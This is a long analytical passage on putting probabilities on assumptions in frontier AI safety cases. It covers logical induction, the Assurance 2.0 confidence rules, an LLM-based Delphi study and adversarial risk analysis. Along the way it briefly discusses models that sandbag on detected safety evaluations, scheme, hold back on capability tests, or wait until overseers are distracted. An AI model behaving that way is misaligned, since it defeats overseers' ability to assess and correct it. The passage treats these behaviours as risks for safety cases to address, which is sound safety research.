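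The betting argument can't help here because it assumes the same omniscience. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact the reviewer doesn't can take her money.

Ian Hacking proposed a relaxed version in 1967, in which a person has to respect a logical connection only once she knows about it. Until someone proves that A entails B, she may be more confident of A than of B, and she may give an unproved conjecture any credence between 0 and 100%. The urn comparison then works again, since she can prefer a bet on 80 red balls to a bet on a conjecture. However, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, the relaxed version doesn't specify what credence she should have before there is a proof. One reviewer could give a conjecture 5% and another 95% without either breaking a rule.

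### Pricing unproved mathematics

Garrabrant and colleagues try to supply the missing rules with logical induction. They imagine a stock market with a share for every statement in a formal language. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents is a credence of 70%. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow process proves theorems one after another, and the market has to set its prices each day without waiting for the proofs.

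Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The condition covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly (formally, in polynomial time). This avoids Eells's objection, because a trader who would need to know a deep theorem in advance doesn't count. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build such a market. Each day, their method combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and finds prices at which it would not trade.

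This condition implies that if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the market will price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents when n is large. It also implies that prices come to reflect patterns among theorems before the slow process can prove them, and that they never settle at certainty without a proof. In the limit, the prices obey all the ordinary rules of probability. So credences about unproved mathematics can follow principles and share a scale with credences about the output of a long computation.

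The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of days grows without end. The logical induction condition forbids only unlimited profits, and a trader who exploits bad prices for a thousand days makes a limited profit. Someone could replace the first thousand days of prices with nonsense and the market would still be a logical inductor. The result therefore doesn't protect a regulator deciding about one theorem on one day. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the bounds on how fast prices improve are poor, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

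No computable method, however good, can both grow certain of every true generalisation as it checks more and more of the cases and have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. Safety arguments contain many generalisations of this kind, such as the claim that a program never produces a particular output on any input.

### VP ≠ VNP

Recent mathematics shows how quickly credences of this kind can change. The determinant and the permanent are numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids too, the determinant subtracts some of the products that the permanent adds. Efficient methods for computing the determinant are well known, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps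 that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. If a developer's safety argument had relied on VP ≠ VNP, one of its premises would have changed from a conjecture to a theorem that day, even though nobody had run an experiment on the system and the claim had always been true. Hacking's kind of credence can register this change by moving from, say, 95% to just short of 100%, but the omniscient kind can't because it was at 100% from the start.

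Credences can fall just as suddenly. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had assumed in many results about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Later that month it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a premise of many other results. This hypothesis holds that the time required to solve the problem of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions at once grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that the new method is slightly faster than exponential.

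Aaronson also put numbers on P ≠ NP, a related claim that is still open. It holds that for some problems, checking a solution is easy but finding one isn't. His credence went from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and back up to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He was doing what a single scale requires, and his evidence consisted entirely of other mathematics. It is much less clear why the proof raised his credence by one percentage point and not five. Garrabrant and colleagues began their paper with the same puzzle about prime numbers. A 2014 theorem on the gaps between primes tempted them to believe the twin prime conjecture more, but they couldn't say by how much.

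Specialists don't agree on the numbers either. In 2018, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams estimated a 20% chance that P = NP, which his colleague Lance Fortnow thought was nearly 20 percentage points too high. Both thought P ≠ NP more likely, but if a safety argument depended on it, Williams's estimate would mean a one-in-five chance of failure and Fortnow's almost none. Williams himself warned that his figures weren't rigorous and that the comparisons between problems mattered more, so his scale was closer to an ordinal one. The gap doesn't seem to have narrowed much, because *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a belief in P ≠ NP that has not wavered.

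A list of credences also covers only the possibilities that someone has thought of. William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, had been following the search for faster ways to multiply large grids of numbers. In October OpenAI reduced the number of steps to about n^2.25 for grids with n rows. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would suggest that none was possible. He hadn't considered that someone might prove 2.25 to be the best possible, as OpenAI did the next month for methods that use only basic arithmetic. A reviewer who scores a developer's list of possible failures may likewise give each item a sensible probability, even though the failure that later happens isn't on the list.

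### Bets that nobody can settle

These conjectures are difficult, but they have exact meanings, so two people who bet on VP ≠ VNP would have agreed on 23 November about who had won. Many conceptual claims in AI safety lack exact meanings. One example is "the model is not scheming", where scheming means roughly that a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Jang and colleagues trained a model that passed far fewer coding tests when the code contained a sign of a safety evaluation. The model hid an ability, but only because its trainers had taught it to, and it may have had no goal beyond that. Two reviewers could agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether it was scheming, and therefore about who should collect the $100.

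Two reviewers' probabilities can mix beliefs about the model with guesses about words. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that a new model performs worse when it recognises a test, and that this is the only sort of scheming they are worried about. One is sure that it counts as scheming, so her credence in scheming is 30%. The other thinks there is a 50% chance that a referee would count it, so his is 15%. A reader who saw only the two scores would wrongly conclude that the reviewers disagree about the model.

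The natural reply is that the reviewers can make the claim more precise before betting on it. They could agree on 500 tasks and bet that the model's pass rate when the tasks contain a sign of testing will be within five percentage points of its pass rate when they don't. Anyone can settle that bet in an afternoon, and the reviewers can use the urn to assign it a credence as easily as they can for the weather. A defender of the single scale could say that a claim too vague to bet on is too vague for a safety argument, which has some merit. If so, requiring a number would have improved the argument.

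But the safety argument needed the vague claim, and the model could pass the sharp test while scheming in some other way. If S is the sharp claim and V the vague one, then

P(V) ≥ P(S) × P(V | S),

where P(V | S) is the probability that V is true given that S is. With 95% for the test and 60% for the step from the test to the absence of scheming, the reviewer has a guarantee of only 57%. The 60% is as hard to settle as the original claim was, so the vagueness is still in the argument, in a less conspicuous place.

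Even in mathematics, a precise claim can be true when the practical claim it stands for is false, or the reverse. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true while existing software copes well with the problems people care about. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when the new method starts to do better than trying every possibility. The input would need at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so no input that fits in a computer's memory is large enough. Someone who had bet on the formal hypothesis would have lost, but the result would not have affected anyone who cared only about whether this method speeds up problems of a realistic size.

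Buhl and colleagues made a similar trade when they counted the agent's incorrect answers instead of asking what it wants.

Another option is to keep the vague wording and settle the bet by what a panel of specialists concludes after a year with full access to the model. Every claim then has a settlement procedure and a place on the scale. But the credence becomes a forecast of the panel's verdict, and if a scheming model could fool the panel, a high number may mean only that the reviewer expects it to do so.

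### Support without experiments

Some theorists expect to rely on conceptual assumptions that no experiment will settle in time. Computational superimitation, for example, is a mathematical proposal for aligning superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). A critic complained that hardly anyone understands its assumptions well enough to question them. Its proponents say they would build such a system only after much more work on the theory. They want to reduce the assumptions to a simple, intuitive core, study the consequences in detail to see whether they form a coherent picture, and connect them with findings from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would also build small models and examine them with tools derived from the theory, though these experiments can't test the full system.

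Each of these steps could reasonably change a reviewer's credence. By logic alone, the assumptions left after one is dropped are at least as likely to all be true as the full set was. Working out the consequences can reveal a contradiction, much as a trader in the imaginary market can profit from a bad price. A link to evolutionary biology brings in evidence that the theorists didn't produce. But the steps mostly show whether confidence should go up or down, and nobody has a rule for how far. The usual check would be to see whether several competent people give similar credences, but if the critic is right about how few understand the assumptions, there may not be enough of them to ask. The proponents support a moratorium on building superintelligence, but without one they don't commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which they expect will never come.

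## What happened when analysts put a probability on every doubt?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, assigned probabilities to the doubts about an argument that a model is too weak to help cyberattackers, which Goemans and colleagues had published a few months earlier. They also calculated how much confidence one part of the argument would deserve. They concluded that nobody should trust the final number as an absolute measure of confidence, but that producing it can improve a safety case.

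The analysts used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised for building and judging safety cases. A reviewer first checks that the argument is sound, which requires that every step follows and that the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest-level claims as true. She then looks for doubts about the argument, called defeaters, tries to refute them, and decides whether those that remain are small enough to accept. Probabilities come only after the soundness check. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby held that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement" and saw the probabilities as useful mainly for less critical systems. Safety engineers tend to be even more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

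### Fifty experts from one model

In the Delphi method, experts estimate something separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 professional roles such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability that a doubt was justified. If the standard deviation of the answers was ten percentage points or more, the copies received one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds, whether or not those answers were well founded.

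They ran this procedure ten times on eight defeaters from the cyber argument. The last column of the table below classifies the defeaters by the kind of assumption they threaten, which Barrett and colleagues did not do.

| Doubt | Estimate (mean ± standard deviation) | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 | Adversarial and empirical |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 | Empirical, with an adversarial part |
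| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 | Empirical, with an adversarial part |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 | Empirical and conceptual |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% ± 6 | Adversarial (the developer) |
| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 | Evaluator competence |
| Developers have limited sight of enhancements to the model | 62% ± 7 | Empirical |
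| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 | Adversarial (the model) |

These figures do little more than separate one doubt from the other seven. The seven lie within 11 points of each other, and neighbouring estimates differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so another run could easily reorder them. The remaining doubt is about the model's own motives, and there is less of a track record for it than for anything else in the table.

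Taken at face value, the estimates would defeat the argument. Even the most likely doubt has a 27% chance of being unfounded, so the chance that all eight are unfounded can't be higher than that. If the doubts were independent, it would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

The small spread over ten runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, not that it is accurate. Averaging 50 answers removes much of the random variation, but it doesn't remove errors that the model makes in every role. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) give the extreme case of a technique that always reports medium confidence, which makes it perfectly repeatable even though it measures nothing.

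Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All had known answers and appeared after the model's training data ended. The procedure was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that events it gave, for example, a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The human forecasters had one advantage, which was that they could follow the news for months longer.

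But good calibration doesn't require much skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The model's forecasts were less extreme than the human ones, which may explain part of its advantage. The copies' forecasts also tended to differ more on questions they got wrong, so large differences could be a useful warning, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

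The eight doubts are also vaguer than the Metaculus questions. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is another bet nobody can settle, at least in that short form.

### From seven numbers to one

To see how doubts add up, Barrett and colleagues expanded a small part of the argument. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to detect any new type and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this promise:

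- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case failing.

Each claim has its own evidence and a side-claim, which is a condition for the evidence to count. For example, a drill of the emergency shutdown counts only if it resembles a real emergency. One more side-claim, that the three activities follow each other without delay, covers the whole step and brings the total to seven components.

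If the side-claim W and the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ together entail the conclusion C, then

P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

Barrett and colleagues treat the two sides as equal, which assumes that the conclusion fails whenever any component does. In this case, the conclusion might hold even if a component failed. For example, if detection took two days and the update three, the system would still be offline within the week.

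The product rule assumes that the components are independent, so that the chance of all being true is

P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the chance that at least one component is false, which can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Writing doubt for 1 minus confidence, this gives

P(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)].

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three leaf claims invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given their evidence. The matching side-claims got 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the side-claim for the whole step got 0.8. The product is

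(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17,

or about 0.2. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 for the claims and 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the side-claims, which add up to 1.5. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, which they round up to 0. A result of 0 doesn't mean that the promise is certain to fail, only that these numbers guarantee nothing.

The paper mistakenly states that the probabilities of the doubts can be added exactly if the doubts are independent. The correct condition is that they are mutually exclusive, meaning no two can be right together. Independent doubts of 40% and 20% are both right 8% of the time, so the chance that at least one is right is 52%, not 60%. The paper also lists independence among the assumptions behind the lower bound, but the bound holds however the doubts are related. The lower bound is therefore the safer rule when one cause, such as a cut to a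 shared budget, could undermine several claims at once.

High confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in the parts. For 95% overall, with equal confidence p in all seven components, the two rules give

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Each component needs a probability of about 99.3%. At 97% each, the product is only 81%. It is hard to see how an expert could justify 99.3% rather than 97% for the claim that executives would switch off a profitable product. A full safety case is also much larger than this fragment, and with a hundred components, each would need about 99.95%.

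Both rules also penalise thoroughness, because any added claim that is even slightly uncertain lowers the total. A developer who writes down an assumption that a competitor leaves unstated gets a worse score for the same system. Assurance 2.0 allowed analysts to correct for this with an adjustment factor, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are ad hoc and subjective. They suggest instead that developers support a claim with several different arguments, or make a weaker, probabilistic claim, such as a limit on the chance of losses above a stated amount.

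### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues found more use for the numbers in deciding what to work on next. Their method begins without any. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the safety case. Many conceptual doubts would therefore go to the front of the queue whatever their probability. For the rest, the team calculates

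score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, impact is how much overall confidence would rise if the team refuted the doubt, and effort is the team's rating, from 0 to 1, of the work involved. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

The analysts compared two doubts about the seven-day promise. The first, that attackers have gone undetected for weeks in the past, had a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6. Refuting it would raise confidence in the leaf claim about detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, an impact of 0.08. The second, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol, had a probability of 0.65, an effort of 0.8 and an impact of 0.03. With all weights set to 1, the first doubt scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the team should investigate undetected attacks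 first.

That example didn't need a formula, because the doubt about undetected attacks is more likely, matters more and takes less work. The weights matter when these considerations conflict. Suppose two doubts take equal effort, but the first has a probability of 0.19 and an impact of 0.40, and the second a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.03. With equal weights, their scores are in the ratio 0.59 to 0.68, so the team starts with the second doubt, even though its impact is small. If the team doubles the weight on impact, the ratio becomes 0.99 to 0.71 and the first doubt takes priority. Barrett and colleagues recognise that impact values tend to be much smaller than probabilities, and advise teams to test how far the order depends on the weights.

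### Bloomfield and Rushby's new rules

In December 2025 the inventors of Assurance 2.0 withdrew their general recommendation of both rules. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that the rules always give very low results for large arguments, and that these results hardly depend on what the argument is. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, but developers use several subclaims for different reasons, and the calculation should reflect the reason. The new method considers the ways the main claim could be false and estimates how many of them, weighted by probability, the subclaims together rule out.

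*Diverse* subclaims check the same thing by different means. Suppose a developer is 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from automated analysis of the code, that a program has no unreachable code. If the two methods fail independently, both miss a problem 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, which leaves 99.5% confidence. *Partitioned* subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard, so the analyst averages them, weighted by each part's share of the risk. With *contained* subclaims, one rules out everything the others do, so only the highest confidence counts. *Cumulative* subclaims build on each other, as the steps of the seven-day promise do, so the analyst estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies these probabilities together. In every case the analyst then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim, such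 as the claim that the two methods are diverse.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |
| Contained | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.80) | 86.5% |
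| Cumulative, with conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Old product rule | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Old sum-of-doubts rule | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, so the analyst's view of how the subclaims are related can matter far more than the confidence in any of them. That view is an assumption, partly a conceptual one, and the error can be large if it is wrong. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%. Several capability tests may look diverse, for example, but a model could defeat them all by holding back.

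The new method still gives low confidence in the seven-day promise. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the probabilities was right in this case because the promise's steps are cumulative. They get 21.8%, but they leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 17%.

The method still relies on assessors or subject experts to estimate the probability that each assumption is true. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some of these estimates are purely subjective, while others, such as the chance of more than a certain number of sensor faults, can draw on historical records. A 90% estimate has the same effect on the result whether it comes from decades of records or a hunch. For subclaims with complicated dependencies, they recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each claim to those it depends on, with a table of conditional probabilities for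 every link. These networks require still more estimates, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the ones in their own example as "plucked from the air".

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence and found implausible results from nine. The other three had no worked example suitable for testing. Most of the techniques' inventors had offered only an illustration in which the answer looked reasonable. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but used it both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. When those students judged the same argument step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 grade on a five-point scale.

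One counterexample involves a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard turned from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the others outweighed it. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the support dropped to 0.08 even though the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

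Another technique calculated 89% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that its list of hazards was complete. When her confidence in the list fell to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. A third technique treated the frequency and severity of failures separately, and it gave identical results for a system whose common failures were trivial and one whose common failures were catastrophic.

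Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these problems arise because the other techniques use probabilities to judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, strong evidence that a hazard is uncontrolled would halt the review before anyone calculated a probability. They also multiply by the confidence that the hazard list is complete, so a system that is 90% safe given a complete list gets 76.5% when that confidence is 85%, and almost nothing when it is 0.1%. This answers the hazard list example well.

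They show how relabelling can change an average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, since ten small pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence than the whole. Their own weights offer a simpler answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten subclaims share the weight of the claim they replace.

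Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about hidden problems is less satisfying, because it relies on the earlier verdict on soundness. Suppose 19 equally weighted subclaims stand at 95% and one at 60%. The average is 93%, and whether the weak subclaim stops the review depends on whether someone was willing to call it true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the separate scores would draw attention to it, which is a good reason to show a regulator those scores as well as the total. They offer no experiment or historical study showing that the new numbers are trustworthy, and the lack of such evidence was Graydon and Holloway's main complaint.

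### Keeping uncertainty apart from disbelief

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory, which several of the twelve techniques use, lets an analyst leave part of her judgment uncommitted. She might put 60% on "safe" and 10% on "unsafe", and leave the other 30% uncommitted. Her belief in safety is then 60%, and its plausibility is 90%, the share not committed against it. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the theory for Assurance 2.0, partly because users of the theory have proposed many competing rules for combining evidence.

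Subjective logic, a related approach, expresses an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend it to whole safety arguments. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, the usual formulas are

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

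An opinion also has a base rate a, the probability the analyst would give the claim without any evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u. With a base rate of 50%, a claim with no observations and a claim with 49 observations for it and 49 against both get a probability of 50%. But their opinions are (0, 0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), so a reader can tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

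Each link in the argument needs two further opinions, one on the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. The analyst can treat assumptions the same way, or leave them unscored and report the conclusion as conditional on them. In a small example, Herd and colleagues started from three pieces of evidence with opinions of (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The main claim came out at (0.74, 0.05, 0.21), more uncertain than any of the evidence because the links were uncertain too. With no evidence, it came out at (0, 0, 1), which means full uncertainty rather than disbelief. This distinction is easy to lose, and when they varied an assumption to see its effect, they labelled one case "full uncertainty" but gave it a disbelief of 1.

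The formulas measure the amount of evidence, not its relevance. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Because the test images might not represent real roads, the researchers added more uncertainty by hand, which was a judgment like any other expert estimate.

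They then updated the opinion while the software ran in a simulator. Confidence rose slowly as long as the software worked. When it missed too many cones, confidence dropped at once, and by more than the standard rules of probability would require. This extra caution is sensible for an alarm, but it means the score no longer measures only how plausible the claim is, so ranking it against ordinary credences would be misleading.

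Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their main rules for combining opinions assume independent evidence, an assumption that fails when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. They also acknowledge that large arguments need a great many opinions about links.

Ranking two assumptions also requires turning each opinion back into a single number. Suppose one assumption has 700 observations in its favour and 300 against, and another has three in its favour and none against. The second ranks higher if the base rate is 50% (80% to 70%), but lower if the base rate is 10% (64% to 70%). For an assumption about a capability that developers have measured in dozens of earlier models, those results can supply the base rate, but for one about a new model's goals, the reviewer may have little to go on but her own guess.

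## Can an assumption about an adversary be scored like any other?

A reviewer who guesses at a new model's goals has little evidence, and the model may react to how people assess it, as human attackers may. Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, such as a cracked weld or a flood, while security engineers deal with attacks. Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest stretch of a sea wall, and if the owners reinforce it, he looks for the next weakest.

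Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields, despite efforts to integrate them. A safety case for frontier AI can't easily separate the two, because it relies on assumptions about both test coverage and what attackers, or the model itself, will try.

### Estimates that change what they measure

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers learn of the ranking and avoid the top two attacks because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because those look too unlikely to succeed. They carry out the third. If the experts then move the third attack to the top, the attackers switch again, so no version of the ranking is ever right. A different group of attackers might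 have no idea what would work and try whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

A forecast about an adversary is accurate only if it still holds after the adversary has reacted to it. Write p for the published probability of an attack, and f(p) for the actual probability once attackers have seen p. The forecast is right only if

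f(p) = p.

Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) its actual probability once p is published. For the failure of a cracked weld, f(p) is the same whatever p is, so better measurement brings p closer to the truth. For an attack, suppose that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, because defenders prepare more for attacks they expect and this deters attackers. If experts correctly estimate an 80% chance before publishing anything, publishing that estimate lowers the chance to 32%. If they then publish 32%, the chance rises to 61%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance that results from publishing it. To find that forecast, the experts would need to know how attackers respond to forecasts, which is the kind of thing they were trying to estimate.

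Keeping the estimates secret would help with this. But a developer writes a safety case to persuade reviewers, and attackers can often infer the estimates from the defences the developer builds.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism had this argument long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. Many of them calculated

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

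where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula is still in circulation: CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a US government page, lists a 2006 method built on it.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors, that the resulting risks can't be added across targets, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a defence budget. He also thought the three numbers were subjective and ambiguous.

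Attackers create a correlation between attacks and vulnerability by choosing when to attack. Suppose a system's defences vary from day to day, so that an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. An engineer who averages over all days puts the vulnerability at 50%. Attackers who wait for a day when the chance is at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time, and those who wait for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time. Brown and Cox observe that the formula has no term for the attackers' patience, which determines the answer. An average over ordinary days would be similarly misleading for a model that waited until its overseers were distracted.

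The dispute became public over a 2006 ranking of 28 biological agents by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its analysts used event trees, which break a scenario into steps and give each step a probability. One analyst told reviewers that adapting the method from nuclear accidents to terrorism was generally straightforward. Experts estimated the probability of each decision terrorists would make, just as they might estimate the probability that a valve sticks.

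In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and also objected to how the assessment treated terrorists' decisions. The experts had estimated what terrorists would do without regard to how much damage each choice would cause, although terrorists presumably care about that. The committee argued that in problems this complex, analysts should work out how likely an adversary is to take each option, which makes that probability "an output of analysis, not an input".

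The committee accepted the probability scale, holding that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed. It told DHS to stop asking experts for ranges of probabilities, because single numbers would have given the same results. But it wanted analysts to derive attackers' choices from the attackers' aims, resources and knowledge. The National Academies' chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three ways to do this, using decision trees, optimisation and game theory. In the optimisation model, defenders invest first, attackers see the investments and choose the most damaging option their resources allow, and defenders then limit the damage with whatever they have in place.

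This model assumes that attackers want to maximise the harm that defenders want to minimise. If attackers want something else, the defenders do better than the model predicts. Its answer is therefore a worst-case bound, much like the one Buhl and colleagues got by treating every error an AI agent makes as sabotage. The committee called it very conservative. The approach also shifts the adversarial assumption rather than removing it, since somebody still has to specify what the attackers know and what resources they have.

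DHS replied with a technical note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt and the views of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods, including event trees, are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on them exclusively, but wanted to add other methods without dropping these. The poll is modest evidence, partly because the specialists were not necessarily familiar with the assessment and so commented only on the methods in general. The note also cites terrorism work by three of the five as examples of the approach.

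Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued in their note that the probability of an attack, like that of an earthquake, depends on what the assessor knows at the time. An analyst can estimate probabilities given the present defences and motives, then estimate them again when the defences change. They admitted that absolute probabilities are very hard to judge here, but thought that rankings and ratios were easier. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues made the same argument in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. If they are right, a reviewer can rank an assumption about attackers like any other, as long as she records the date it applies to.

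### What the attackers can find out

Brown and Cox answered with an example in which the attackers never see the defenders' estimates. The attackers have the resources for only one of two plans. Everyone agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defenders can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

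If the attackers know no more than the defenders, they choose B, and the defenders should prepare heavily for B. But if the attackers can first find out whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that they learn it will and use it. Otherwise they use A, which works 30% of the time. In that case, preparing heavily for B saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 for preparing lightly for both A and B.

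Brown and Cox also describe attackers who can research both plans and who use A if both would work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attackers can research | Chance they choose A | Chance they choose B | Deaths if defenders prepare heavily for B | Deaths if they prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
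| Both plans | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defenders' beliefs about the plans are the same in every row, but the chance of A varies from zero to 40%. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in its worst row, which here means preparing lightly for both.

A defender of probabilities can reply that the rows are just three more possibilities to weigh. When she gives them equal probability, she expects 194,000 deaths if she prepares heavily for B and 136,000 if she prepares for both. If she is 70% sure of the first row and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the figures are about 120,000 and 127,000, and she should concentrate on B. The scale still works, but the choice now depends on her credence about what the attackers can find out, and she may have very little to base it on.

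Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. This goes too far if it means that analysts can't assign probabilities to what they don't know, since people do so for tomorrow's weather. The better version is that such probabilities can be a poor guide, and that the defenders' own data may not reveal this.

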